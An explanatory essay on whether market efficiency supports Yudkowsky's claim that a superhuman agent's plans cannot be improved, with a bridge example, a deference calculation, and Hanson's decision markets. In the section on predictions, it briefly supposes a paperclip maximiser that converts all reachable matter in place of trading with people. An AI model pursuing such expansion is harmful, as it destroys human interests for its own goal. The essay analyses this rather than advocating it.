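# Can market efficiency tell us whether a superhuman agent's actions could be improved?

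## What efficient prices, efficient estimates and efficient actions each claim

The efficient-market hypothesis, in its usual form, is the theory in financial economics that competition between traders makes the price of a share or bond reflect all available information. If so, an investor who studies that information cannot expect to earn more than the normal return for the risk he takes. "Efficient" here describes only how well prices reflect information, so a market with efficient prices may still have high fees, foolish customers and companies that waste money.

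Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of machines more capable than people, applied the idea of market efficiency to agents, meaning anything that forms estimates and picks actions in pursuit of goals, whether a program, a person or a firm. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, his entry on the website Arbital, defines two properties that a very capable agent might have. An agent is epistemically efficient if its estimates contain no error that we could predict, and instrumentally efficient if its actions serve its own goals at least as well as any plan we could name. The comparison with markets fits epistemic efficiency closely. How far it supports instrumental efficiency is disputed, and the dispute depends on exactly what each claim means.

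### Efficient prices

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the hypothesis its mathematical core in 1965. *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, 2015, a reprint of the 1965 paper) starts from a fairly general random model of prices and derives that each price change is uncorrelated with earlier ones and that the asset's holder has an expected gain of zero. Samuelson then loosens the result to allow a constant average percentage gain per unit of time.

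The reasoning is easiest to follow with a futures contract, an agreement to buy a commodity on a later date at a price that both sides fix now. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a review of the theory and its tests, summarises the version that Samuelson and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot worked out. Take a contract for wheat in September, and suppose that its price on any day is the best estimate, given that day's information, of what wheat will sell for in September. Tomorrow's price will then be tomorrow's best estimate. If traders could already see that tomorrow's estimate would on average be higher than today's, today's estimate would be too low by their own lights, and they would raise it now. The expected change from one day to the next is therefore zero. Write S for the September price, p₀ and p₁ for the contract's price today and tomorrow, Φ₀ and Φ₁ for the information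 that traders have on those days, and E(S | Φ) for the average of S over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given Φ. Then:

E(p₁ | Φ₀) = E( E(S | Φ₁) | Φ₀ ) = E(S | Φ₀) = p₀

Shares need one more term, because people who hold shares want payment for waiting and for bearing risk. That payment is the normal return, r. Fama's condition for an efficient price is, in slightly simplified notation,

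E(p₁ | Φ) = (1 + r) × p₀

or in words: the expected next price, given today's information, is today's price plus a normal return. A share that trades at £100, with a normal return of half a per cent a month, should have an expected price of £100.50 in a month's time. If some trader has a signal that the true expectation is £110, he buys, and so do others who have the signal, and their buying pushes the price up until the signal is in it. That is the mechanism in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, and it needs competition, fairly free entry and cheap information in order to work.

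Fama applies this to trading rules. A trading rule that uses only the information in Φ is a list of amounts to put into each security. Its excess gain is the sum of those amounts, each multiplied by the security's excess return, which is its return minus its normal return. Every excess return has an expected value of zero, so the expected excess gain of any such rule is also zero, whatever the amounts.

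The condition can't be tested until someone specifies r, and economists have rival theories of what return is normal for a given risk. When a trading rule appears to beat the market, either the price didn't reflect some information or the tester used the wrong r. Fama accepts this as unavoidable if the theory is to be testable.

An efficient price need not be correct. Suppose a drug company's share trades at £100 a month before a court ruling, with the same normal return of half a per cent. The share will be worth £151 if the company wins and £50 if it loses, and the odds are even. The average is £100.50, as efficiency requires. Once the court rules, the £100 price will look wrong by about £50, in a direction nobody could have known beforehand. A trader could still have known other things, such as that the price was about to move sharply. Early writers on the subject required price changes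 to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution (a random walk). Fama, in *My Life in Finance*, credits Samuelson and Mandelbrot with showing that this was too strong and that efficiency requires only that departures from the normal return average out to zero, given what people knew beforehand.

Yudkowsky limits the comparison to short-term prices in heavily traded markets. He rejects, for example, the claim that somebody can reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of large American companies a month ahead. He says that sharp corrections happen all the time, but that we don't find people who can reliably predict them.

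### Efficient for whom

Φ in Fama's condition can be any body of information, so a price may be efficient with respect to one body of information but not another. Fama sorted tests of efficiency by the information they used. Weak-form tests take Φ to be the history of past prices, semi-strong tests add whatever is obviously public (earnings announcements, stock splits), and strong-form tests ask whether some people profit from information that others cannot get. He found no important evidence against the hypothesis in the weak and semi-strong tests, and limited evidence against it in the strong-form tests. He also called the full hypothesis an extreme one that nobody should expect to be literally true.

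Weinberger (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information*, goes further and makes market efficiency relative to the individual participant. He measures the information in a message by how far it shifts the probabilities on which the receiver bases a decision. A message that the receiver cannot process therefore carries no information for him, however long it is. Weinberger then restates the efficient-market hypothesis as the claim that none of the information available to a given participant helps him earn above-market returns, so the same market can be efficient for one participant and inefficient for another.

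Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, ties the difference to computing power. In one example, a price alternates between 6 and 5, with a 7 at regular intervals. The market is efficient for traders who don't notice the pattern, but not for the first trader who looks at the latest price change. Weinberger grades markets by the strongest class of machine that fails to profit from them, from machines with a fixed, finite number of internal states up to any general-purpose computer. His real-world case is the Medallion Fund of the firm Renaissance, which by his figures returned an average of 39.9% a year after fees from 1989 to 2022, with only one year below 20%. A fund chosen for its record is weak evidence, since some fund has to have the best record. But luck seems an unlikely explanation for a run that long, so the market probably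 wasn't efficient relative to that firm.

Weinberger notes an awkward consequence of his restatement. A market is automatically efficient to anybody who can extract nothing from the information, including somebody who has too much of it to read. Efficiency relative to a weak observer is therefore very easy to achieve, and may reflect the observer's limits more than any merit in the price. The same is true of any claim that an agent is efficient "relative to you", so the interesting claims are those that hold relative to strong observers.

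### Efficient estimates

Yudkowsky defines epistemic efficiency relative to an observer. An agent is efficient to you within some domain, such as weather or engineering, if you cannot predict directional biases in its estimates. His example on Arbital is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. People should not assume that a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, knows the exact number, but they also should not believe they can tell in advance that it will overestimate the number by 10%. Any reasoning that leads a person to expect the overestimate should also be available to the machine, which can then lower its estimate to correct for it.

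The wheat argument also applies here. In the market, other traders correct a foreseeable error because they can profit from it, but the agent has to correct its own. It will do so if it can follow every line of reasoning that the observer can and wants its estimates to be accurate.

In symbols, let X be the true value of some quantity, a the agent's estimate of it, and I everything that the observer knows, with the number a included. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to that observer if, for every quantity in the domain,

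E(X − a | I) = 0

The expectation is the observer's own, and the condition is equivalent to E(X | I) = a. An observer who takes the agent to be efficient will therefore replace his own best guess with the agent's number once he hears it. There is no term like r, because nobody needs payment for holding an estimate.

### Efficient actions

Instrumental efficiency is about an agent's policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. (Yudkowsky writes "strategy", and "plan" is fine where the difference doesn't matter.) An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its policy achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one you can think of. Yudkowsky calls an agent simply "efficient" if it is efficient in both senses relative to all of humanity, in every domain, and he thinks that such an agent would almost surely be a superintelligence.

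Let π* be the policy that the agent chose, and U(π) the value of the outcome, by the agent's goals, if the agent were to follow π. Let Π be the set of all policies in the domain that the observer can name and that the agent could have carried out. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to the observer if

E(U(π) | I) ≤ E(U(π*) | I) for every π in Π

where I is again everything that the observer knows, and now includes the fact that the agent chose π*.

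That last inclusion matters because an observer may have any opinion about the best plan until he sees which one the agent picked. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody claims that the machine would do X, and we can think of a plan Y that would make more paperclips. We should conclude that the machine won't do X, but not that it will do Y, since it may have found something better than either. If it does X anyway, we should take its choice as evidence that either Y had a flaw we missed or X would make more paperclips than we thought.

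The rival plan must also be in the same domain and available to the agent. An ordinary player may regard a chess program as efficient relative to himself, because he should not expect any move he finds by looking at the board to be better than the program's. He could beat the program by unplugging it, but that would not show that its chess moves could be improved.

Under Yudkowsky's short definition, the agent's strategy achieves at least as much "utility or expected utility" as any you can think of. If "utility" is taken literally, one lucky guess would refute the claim. In his longer explanation, he claims more carefully that humans cannot expect to imagine an improvement. Someone who names fifty alternatives may well have named one that would have turned out better, just as someone always holds the share that rose most last year. The claim is that they could not have picked out the better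 alternative beforehand.

Whether a better plan counts against the agent's efficiency depends on how the observer found it. If he relied on a fact that came to light only after the decision, it does not. If he found the plan by thinking harder about facts that were there all along, and still expects it to do better after taking the agent's choice into account, the agent was not efficient relative to an observer with that much time to think. A claim of efficiency therefore has to specify how long the observer has. Yudkowsky treats the chess program as efficient relative to an ordinary person, but makes an exception for an International Grandmaster with hours to study the position.

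U plays much the same role in this condition as r does in Fama's. An observer who is wrong about the agent's goals will mistake good actions for blunders, and nobody can test the claim without assuming something about those goals.

### One bridge, two claims

Suppose a city wants a road bridge over an estuary and gives the job to an agent whose goal is to minimize expected cost while meeting the city's load and safety requirements. The observer is a civil engineer who has the same ground surveys as the agent.

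The agent forecasts that a cable-stayed bridge will cost £400 million. The engineer thinks the cost depends on the price of steel. He sees a 40% chance that steel will be expensive and the bridge will cost £460 million, and a 60% chance that steel will be cheap and the bridge will cost £360 million, so his average in millions is 0.4 × 460 + 0.6 × 360 = 400. The forecast is therefore efficient relative to him, although he is certain that the bridge will not cost £400 million. If he had known that the agent's forecasts are usually 10% too low, he would have expected £440 million, and the forecast would not have been efficient relative to him.

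Before the agent chooses a design, the engineer estimates that a concrete arch would cost £370 million and a steel truss £430 million. The agent picks the cable-stayed bridge. If the engineer takes the agent to be instrumentally efficient relative to him, he has to revise his estimate for the arch, since he has already accepted £400 million for the cable-stayed design.

| Design | Engineer's expected cost before the choice | After the choice, if he takes the agent to be efficient |
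|---|---|---|
| Cable-stayed (the agent's choice) | £400 million | £400 million |
| Concrete arch | £370 million | £415 million |
| Steel truss | £430 million | £430 million |

He goes back to the surveys and sees that he had underrated the problem of an arch pushing outwards against banks that are probably clay. He now estimates a 25% chance that the banks are rock and the arch costs £340 million, and a 75% chance that they are clay and it costs £440 million. The average is £415 million.

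Suppose instead that he goes back, finds nothing wrong, and still expects the arch to cost £370 million. Then the agent is not instrumentally efficient relative to him. Its forecast for the cable-stayed bridge is as good as it ever was. An agent to which an arch had never occurred could forecast the cost of its own bridge without any predictable error and still build the wrong one. The claim about the estimate concerns a single number. The claim about the choice compares the chosen design with the arch, the truss and every other bridge that the engineer could propose, so it has as many parts as he has ideas. (A ferry might be cheaper than any of them, but the city asked for a bridge.)

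The figures also show that a good choice can look worse in hindsight. Assume that the price of steel is independent of the ground conditions, and that the arch needs too little steel for that price to matter. The arch would then be £20 million cheaper than the cable-stayed bridge in 45% of cases, £120 million cheaper in 10%, and £80 million more expensive in the remaining 45%. It would be cheaper 55% of the time but cost £15 million more on average. An engineer who accepts that the agent chose well can therefore consistently say, before digging starts, that the arch will probably look like the better choice afterwards, but not that he expects it to save money.

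### The question and three answers

Yudkowsky argues that an agent far more capable than we are could think of any plan we can, so we should be as slow to claim we can improve its plans as to claim a sure profit on the stock exchange. Advocates of decision markets, which price an outcome conditional on each option, argue that a market can choose well if somebody takes the option with the best price, so efficiency carries over from prices to actions. Sceptics object that a price is only an estimate, and that a system whose estimates nobody can fault may still act badly. Yudkowsky concedes much of this, writing that asset markets have no counterpart to instrumental efficiency.

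## The argument that we could not improve on a superhuman agent's plans

The engineer in the bridge example raised his estimate for the arch once he knew that the agent had passed it over. Yudkowsky's case for instrumental efficiency is, in effect, an argument that people should make such revisions whenever they face a sufficiently capable agent. On Arbital he says that the agent must be able to conceive of any useful strategy that humans can, and to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as theirs. If we add that it acts on what it works out, which he takes for granted, the case has three premises:

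1. The agent can represent any plan that we can, and it considers that plan along with its own.
2. It values plans, by its own goals, at least as accurately as we do.
3. It carries out the plan that it values most highly.

If all three hold, we cannot expect any plan that we name to serve the agent's goals better than the plan it picked.

### Why the conclusion follows

The agent has considered the arch and must have estimated its cost at £400 million or more, because otherwise it would be building an arch. If the agent's estimate is better than the engineer's, he should adopt it. He can do so without seeing it, because he only needs to know that it isn't below £400 million.

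In symbols, let V(π) be the agent's estimate of U(π), and let V alone stand for its estimates of all the plans together. The agent has a V(π) for every plan π that we can name, and it picked the plan with the highest, so V(π*) ≥ V(π). Suppose also that the agent's estimates are so good that our own knowledge adds nothing to them, so that E(U(π) | I, V) = V(π) for every plan. Then

E(U(π*) − U(π) | I, V) = V(π*) − V(π) ≥ 0

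We don't see the agent's estimates V, but the inequality holds whatever they are. It therefore also holds on average over all the values they might take, and this averaged inequality is the condition for instrumental efficiency.

This argument uses the same kind of averaging as the wheat argument, but it involves no traders, prices or profits. Its three premises do not depend on a stock market existing, and even a perfectly efficient one would not establish any of them. The market serves only as a precedent, since people have learned to distrust their feeling that a price is wrong, and we might learn to distrust our feeling that a plan is wrong too.

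The premise about accuracy has to be stronger than it sounds. Suppose the agent's cost estimates are typically out by £10 million and the engineer's by £30 million, and that their errors are unrelated. The best combined estimate gives nine-tenths of the weight to the agent's figure and one-tenth to the engineer's. If the agent puts the arch at £403 million and the engineer puts it at £370 million, the combined figure is £399.7 million. Both put the cable-stayed bridge at £400 million, so the agent alone would choose that bridge, but the arch is £300,000 cheaper on the combined estimates. The engineer could therefore improve slightly on the agent's choice, even though the agent was three times as accurate.

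That is why the derivation works only if the engineer's knowledge adds nothing. An agent can meet that condition if it has all his facts and can follow all his reasoning, since it can then do the weighting itself. Cleverness alone might not be enough, because a clever agent might still not know about the shelf of rock on the north bank where the engineer fished as a boy.

An agent can also be superhuman at something without meeting the argument's premises. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could, yet people can often see a better strategy for a company than the one it is following. An executive may turn down a profitable course because he fears personal legal liability. In such a case, someone inside the company knew of the better plan and valued it correctly, but the company still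 didn't carry it out. A single program has no executives who worry about lawsuits, so it may more easily act on its own best estimate, depending on how its makers built it.

### What we learn when the agent does X

Yudkowsky mostly uses the argument to rebut predictions about what a machine would do, as he did with the paperclip maximiser and its plans X and Y. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry about strategies that agents with very different goals would share, gives an example in which the proposed X is to trade with people and respect their property. Y is to spread as far as possible and turn all reachable matter into paperclips, which might yield 10⁵⁵ of them if nobody interfered. If we can't see how trade would yield as many, we should reject the prediction that the machine would trade, at least until somebody describes a form of trade that does.

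Showing that trade would make more paperclips than doing nothing isn't enough to predict that a paperclip-maximizing agent would trade, because it may have better options. Similarly, you could get to San Francisco by paying one person $20,000 for a plane ticket, but you probably won't if another person sells the ticket for $400.

Y also gives us a lower bound on how well we should expect the agent to do. If spreading out would yield 10⁵⁵ paperclips, we should expect the agent to get at least that many. We can predict this without knowing its method, much as we can be confident that a strong chess program will beat us without knowing where it will move. But the agent only has to do as well as Y would really do, which may be much worse than we think.

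If the machine does X after all, Yudkowsky concludes that we misjudged one of the two plans, but he advises against dwelling on that possibility in advance. He thinks we should usually just say that the machine wouldn't do X because Y would produce more paperclips. Otherwise we end up taking X seriously only because somebody mentioned it. This seems like sound debating advice, but it can make the prediction look more certain than it is. If we are 80% sure that Y is better than X, there is a 20% chance that we are wrong, and in that case even a flawless agent might do X.

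His conclusion also takes the agent's goal and competence as given. In the example, we know that the machine wants paperclips because Yudkowsky says so. If we saw a real agent do X, the reason might instead be that it wants something else or has made a mistake.

### The time machine

People who resist this reasoning often imagine explaining to the machine that humans are very productive and that trade would benefit it. To break this habit, Yudkowsky's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, on Arbital, describes a time machine connected to an output channel. The machine determines how many paperclips would result from every possible output, then emits the output with the highest count. It has no mind or intentions, so there is nobody to persuade, and its output depends only on which future contains the most paperclips.

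He warns that this is a poor guide to what a real agent could do, because the time machine is strictly more powerful than any agent with limited computing power. It could break a 4,096-bit encryption key instantly by outputting whichever of the roughly 10¹²³³ strings of that length worked. An instrumentally efficient agent need not be able to do this, because its plans only have to be at least as good as the ones we can name, and we can't name the key either.

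Another difference matters more for judging plans. The time machine picks whatever will turn out best, so nobody could improve on its choice even in hindsight, whereas an efficient agent picks the option with the best expected outcome. If the choice were between the arch and the cable-stayed bridge, the time machine would build the arch in the 55% of cases where it turns out cheaper, but the agent would build the cable-stayed bridge every time. Somebody who thinks of a superintelligence as a time machine may take an unlucky outcome as proof of a bad decision.

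In Yudkowsky's account, the agent and the time machine are alike in that we cannot detect any habit that loses them paperclips. (Chess programs of the 1980s had visible habits of this kind, such as moving the queen too often.) According to Arbital, we can therefore reason about an efficient agent mostly as if it maximised expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. So the three premises may not be the only route to efficiency, since an agent that had learned excellent habits and never compared plans would look the same from outside.

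The time machine metaphor can't show whether there is any agent whose plans we could not improve. The time machine's plans can't be improved by definition, because it has direct access to outcomes and does not need to estimate how good a plan is.

### How reliable the agent has to be

Unlike a time machine, a real agent sometimes picks the worse plan, and how much we should learn from its choice depends on how often it does. Suppose we are 80% sure that Y is better than X, and that we are well calibrated, so that in 1,000 cases like this one Y is better in 800 and X in 200. The better plan here is the better bet on the available facts, since no agent could always foresee which plan would turn out luckier. Suppose also that the agent must pick one of the two, and picks the better one 99% of the time, whether that is X or Y.

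The agent will pick X in 198 of the 200 cases where X is better, and by mistake in 8 of the 800 cases where Y is better. So Y is better in only 8 of the 206 cases where the agent picks X. When we see it pick X, our confidence that Y is better should therefore fall from 80% to about 4%.

If the agent picks the better plan only 70% of the time, it picks X in 140 of the 200 cases where X is better and in 240 of the 800 where Y is better. Y is the better plan in 240 of the 380 cases where it picks X, so our confidence in Y falls only to about 63%, and we should still think that the agent has made a mistake.

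The general rule is simple. Let c be our confidence in Y and r the agent's reliability. After the agent picks X, we should think X the likelier to be better if

c(1 − r) < (1 − c)r

which simplifies to c < r. We should defer when the agent's reliability exceeds our own confidence. The table shows how confident we should still be in Y after the agent has picked X.

| Our confidence in Y beforehand | Agent right 70% of the time | Agent right 90% of the time | Agent right 99% of the time |
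|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 63% | 31% | 4% |
| 95% | 89% | 68% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |

This makes instrumental efficiency a matter of degree. An agent that is right 90% of the time is efficient relative to us for plans about which we are 60% or 80% sure, but not for plans about which we are 95% sure. It would be efficient without qualification only if its reliability exceeded our confidence in every plan we can name, including the few we are surest of. People who claim to be 99.9% sure are wrong far more than one time in a thousand, so cases in the bottom row should be rarer than they seem, but they do exist. If the agent's drawings left out the road, the engineer could conclude that this was a mistake without looking for a deeper reason.

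The rule c < r also assumes that whichever plan is better, it is better by the same amount. Suppose instead that Y's advantage, if Y is better, is ten times as large as X's would be if X were better. We should then prefer Y unless the probability that it is better falls below one in eleven. If we start out 80% confident that Y is better, the agent's preference for X should change our choice only if the agent is right more than about 97.6% of the time.

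We also need r to describe the agent's reliability in cases like the one in dispute, because its overall average can mislead. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 choices and gets 10 wrong, but all 10 errors are among 20 choices that depended on how the local council would vote, which the engineer understands and the agent doesn't. The agent is right 99% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on those 20, no better than a coin flip. Its picking X in one of those cases should therefore leave our 80% unchanged, and we could still be right to overrule it.

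### A short proof from the comments

If somebody could prove that a superintelligence never makes an error we can predict, we would not have to estimate r. One commenter on Arbital offers a proof that it would be "efficient at all tasks", from two assumptions. First, an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about. Second, a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. Now suppose that a human could predict such an error. The superintelligence could predict it too, so it would know that it was biased, and it would already have made the correction. (The comment actually ends by concluding that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient", which must be a slip for "inefficient".)

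The argument is valid, but its assumption about predicting errors contains nearly the whole conclusion. An agent that corrects every bias it knows of expects its remaining error to be zero on average. So if no human can predict that error better than the agent, no human can do better than guessing zero, which is what epistemic efficiency means.

Making the assumption true by definition doesn't help much, since we would then have to ask whether a given machine counts as a superintelligence. We also can't infer the assumption from the machine's skill at the task itself. A professor may understand his book better than anyone, but a secretary who has recorded his last six missed deadlines can better predict whether he will miss the next one.

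A more useful claim is that an agent corrects the biases it knows about. If the engineer tells the agent that its forecasts are usually 10% too low, and the agent can verify this, it will raise its next forecast. Such errors should not last long once someone points them out.

Even so, the proof covers only predictions. An agent that knows the size and direction of an error in its prediction can subtract it. But knowing that a bridge will cost £30 million more than it should doesn't tell anybody what to build instead. We could apply the proof to the agent's valuation of every plan that we can name, which would give us the premise that it values plans as accurately as we do. We would still have to assume that it considered our plan and that it acts on its valuations.

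We could also rewrite the proof to apply directly to plans. Suppose the agent never knowingly carries out a plan when it has a better one, and is better than any human at finding improvements to its plans. Then no human can find an improvement that it has missed. But assuming that the agent is better at finding improvements is the same as assuming instrumental efficiency.

### Whether anybody needs so strong a property

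Another commenter on Arbital accepts the definitions but doubts that they matter. He has seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency, which he treats as roughly equivalent to being smarter than us in every way. People usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways, and he doesn't think that the safety problem or a machine's economic value changes in kind when the machine overtakes us in the last remaining way. He thinks that point is a fundamental threshold only for how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. He concludes that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none.

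He adds that the assumption makes the safety problem easier, presumably because a designer could then rely on the machine to understand whatever a person would. For his own work he is willing to assume, at least as a first step, that the agent is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate, which is a much weaker condition than efficiency relative to all of humanity.

Yudkowsky replies that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and that it has understandable precedents in market prices and superhuman game-playing. The concept distinguishes a superintelligence from a corporation, which some people had called superintelligent, and provides a short answer to anyone who says that an AI will do something for a reason that a human could see through. He concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

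The precedent in market prices covers only half the property, as Yudkowsky concedes. The appeal to raw cognitive power depends on the three premises coming true, which they may well do, but Yudkowsky doesn't say how much power that would take. His claim that an AI can't be superhuman at chess without being efficient at it seems too strong, because a program could beat every human and still occasionally make a move that a grandmaster with hours to think could improve.

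The short answer holds up best, and it assumes very little. We only have to assume that a paperclip maximiser won't miss something a person notices in five minutes to conclude that it wouldn't trade with us when it could plainly make more paperclips another way. In terms of the figures above, its reliability on that one comparison has to exceed our confidence. So most such arguments don't need efficiency relative to all of humanity, as the commenter says, but they do need some efficiency, as Yudkowsky says.

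The full property matters for the question the commenter sets aside, which is whether people would have anything left to contribute. If an agent is efficient relative to all of humanity, no human adviser can expect to improve its plans. If it is only right 99% of the time, an engineer who is justifiably 99.9% sure of his objection should still speak up, because he will be right in about ten of every eleven such disputes.

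## The argument that markets can choose actions by pricing them

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a single, very capable agent. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes getting good choices from ordinary people by having them bet money on how well each option would turn out. The decision maker commits to taking the option with the best price. Hanson calls these betting markets decision markets, and he calls the scheme futarchy when a government makes its decisions this way. If it works, efficient prices can produce efficient actions, at least among the options that have a price.

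### One market for each option

In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, such as an improved version of GDP, and that speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A policy would become law when betting market prices clearly imply that it would increase expected welfare.

Suppose the city planning the estuary bridge has no agent to consult, and opens one market for the cable-stayed design and another for the concrete arch. A contract in each market pays £1 for every £1 million that its design ends up costing. If the city doesn't build that design, the exchange cancels every trade in the market and returns everybody's money. On an announced day, the city builds the design with the lower price.

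A trader who thinks an arch would cost £415 million, and who sees the contract selling at £370, expects to make £45 on each contract if the city builds an arch and nothing if it doesn't. As on the stock exchange, buying by traders like him pushes the price up to £415. In symbols, let W be the payout, A the event that the city takes the option, and p the price. A buyer's expected gain is

P(A) × (E(W | A) − p)

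which is zero when p = E(W | A). The chance that the city takes the option affects how much he expects to make, but not the price at which his profit disappears. So each market's price should settle at the traders' conditional estimate, meaning their estimate of what follows if the city takes that option.

The same method would work for smaller decisions. In a conversation written up by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Hanson suggested that an aid organisation could use it to compare projects such as water purification by how much each would reduce deaths in a region. He also wanted markets in the share price of each of the 500 largest American companies, conditional on whether its chief executive leaves in the next quarter.

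### Hanson's case for it

Hanson starts from the large differences in wealth between nations. He thinks natural resources and human abilities can't explain most of these differences, and he attributes much of the gap to policies that hurt nearly everybody in the countries that adopted them. Usually somebody understood beforehand why the policy was bad, but the government didn't use that knowledge. He thinks putting those experts in charge wouldn't solve the problem, because they might then serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who know most.

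With a betting market, nobody has to identify the experts. People who know they are ignorant stay out, and people who don't know it lose their money and leave. Hanson points out that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of experts, and that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts. He adds that betting markets have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts.

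Economists readily recommend policies because a statistical analysis suggests that they raise GDP, and Hanson (2013) also argues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* that they should be willing to endorse similar advice from a market. In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, he argues that rich people who push up a price to get the policy they want in effect subsidise everyone who trades against them, so large decisions, which tempt manipulators most, should also reward accurate traders most.

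Part of this argument rests on the record of markets that only forecast, such as racetrack betting. Bets don't affect how fast a horse runs, and the bookmaker settles all of them whichever horse wins. In a decision market, the prices determine which option is taken, and the exchange settles only the bets on that option. The racetrack is good evidence that the prices will accurately estimate some quantity, but the city needs that quantity to be the effect of choosing each option.

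### What goes with a choice and what the choice causes

People in hospital are more likely to die this month than people at home because they are sicker, so the difference is no reason to keep sick people out of hospital. Similarly, E(W | A) is the average outcome in the cases where somebody takes option A, and those cases may differ from the others in ways that A didn't cause. A decision maker wants to know the average outcome if he takes A whatever the circumstances, which statisticians write as E(W | do(A)). A's causal effect is the difference between E(W | do(A)) and the same quantity for the alternative.

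*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example where prices are misleading even though every trader knows everything. It is October 2016, and Americans are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Kim Jong-un, who hates Clinton, has been talking about a nuclear attack on an American city, and a rival may overthrow him. A trustworthy demon announces that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that the choice of president does not affect the risk of attack in any of them.

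| State | Kim overthrown? | Winner if nobody intervenes | American city attacked, whoever is president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

The attack happens in two states out of seven, so the risk is 2/7 with either president. Suppose traders can buy contracts that pay $100 for each combination of winner and outcome. "Clinton wins and there is an attack" describes one of the seven states, so it sells for about $14.29, and "Clinton wins and there is no attack" sells for $28.57. Voters who want to know the risk under Clinton will divide $14.29 by the sum of the two prices and get 1/3. The same calculation for Bush gives 1/4, so electing Clinton looks more dangerous even though the choice doesn't affect the risk.

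The reason is that Kim's survival affects both the election and the attack. Clinton wins in half of the cases where Kim stays in power but only a third of those where he loses it, so her victory raises the probability that he is still in power from 4/7 to 2/3. If he is in power, there is an even chance of an attack, so the probability of an attack given her victory is half of 2/3, or 1/3. The traders have made no mistake, since they would lose money by offering any other odds.

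One fix is to include the common cause in the markets. Separate markets could give the risk under Clinton if Kim survives (1/2) and if he falls (0). Voters could then weight these risks by the probabilities that he survives (4/7) and falls (3/7), which gives the correct risk of 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7. But Anders_H notes that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes would require 1,024 markets for every option, and people would argue about which causes to include.

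His preferred fix is for the voters to commit absolutely to following the prices, and for the exchange to reverse all bets on the losing candidate. Kim's fate could then affect the election only through the prices. He thought this would work in theory, though it allows only one measure of success, and the exchange may struggle to reverse trades with people who have already withdrawn their winnings. But futarchy's basic rule is also to follow the prices, so if he was right, the objection mostly applies to markets that are only advisory.

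### Two coins

The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that obeying the prices doesn't solve the problem. Hanson quotes and answers Dynomight's challenge in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Dynomight's example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that the side is heads. An organiser opens a market for each coin, flips whichever has the higher price, pays that coin's contract holders $1 if it lands heads, and refunds the holders of the other coin's contracts.

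Coin A is slightly better, but a trader may want to pay more for coin B because somebody else may find out whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they will bid its price up and the trader will collect $1. If it always lands tails, they will bid its price down and the trader will get his money back.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders priced B far above A, although they all knew that A was more likely to land heads. Afterwards the prices were right, and the organiser could safely have chosen the coin with the higher price. Dynomight then described a version in which the prices can stay wrong until the organiser chooses. Every day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. On a 1 he closes the markets and immediately flips the coin with the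 higher price, on a 2 he reveals the truth about coin B, and otherwise he does nothing.

We can work out what coin B should cost. Call its price before any reveal U, and suppose that it leads. The flip and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If the flip comes first, a contract pays 59 cents on average. If the reveal comes first, there is a 59% chance that the contract pays $1 and a 41% chance that the trader gets U back. So

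U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U)

which gives U ≈ 0.74. The mistake costs only one percentage point when coin A lands heads 60% of the time, but B would cost 74 cents even if A landed heads 70% of the time. The organiser would then have an even chance of flipping a 59% coin when he could have flipped a 70% one.

Nobody can make money by correcting this. A trader could sell coin B until its price falls below coin A's, but if the flip then comes before the reveal, the organiser flips A and cancels the bets on B. The trader's sales therefore stand only if the reveal comes first and shows heads, in which case he must pay $1 on each contract he sold for about 70 cents.

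Dynomight also claims to have proved that no other payout rule would make traders bid what they really believe. Let the payout depend in any way at all on what the trader paid, the final price and the outcome, provided that he gets his money back when the final price falls below some threshold. Then take two traders with these beliefs about a coin:

| | Chance that the bet stands | Chance of heads if it stands | Chance of heads if the exchange cancels it | Chance of heads overall |
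|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Second trader | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

They disagree about the coin by 20 percentage points. But the disagreement is entirely about cases in which both get a refund, so any payout rule is worth the same to both of them and they will bid the same amount. (The first version of the proof assumed too little, and Dynomight strengthened it after a reader found the gap.)

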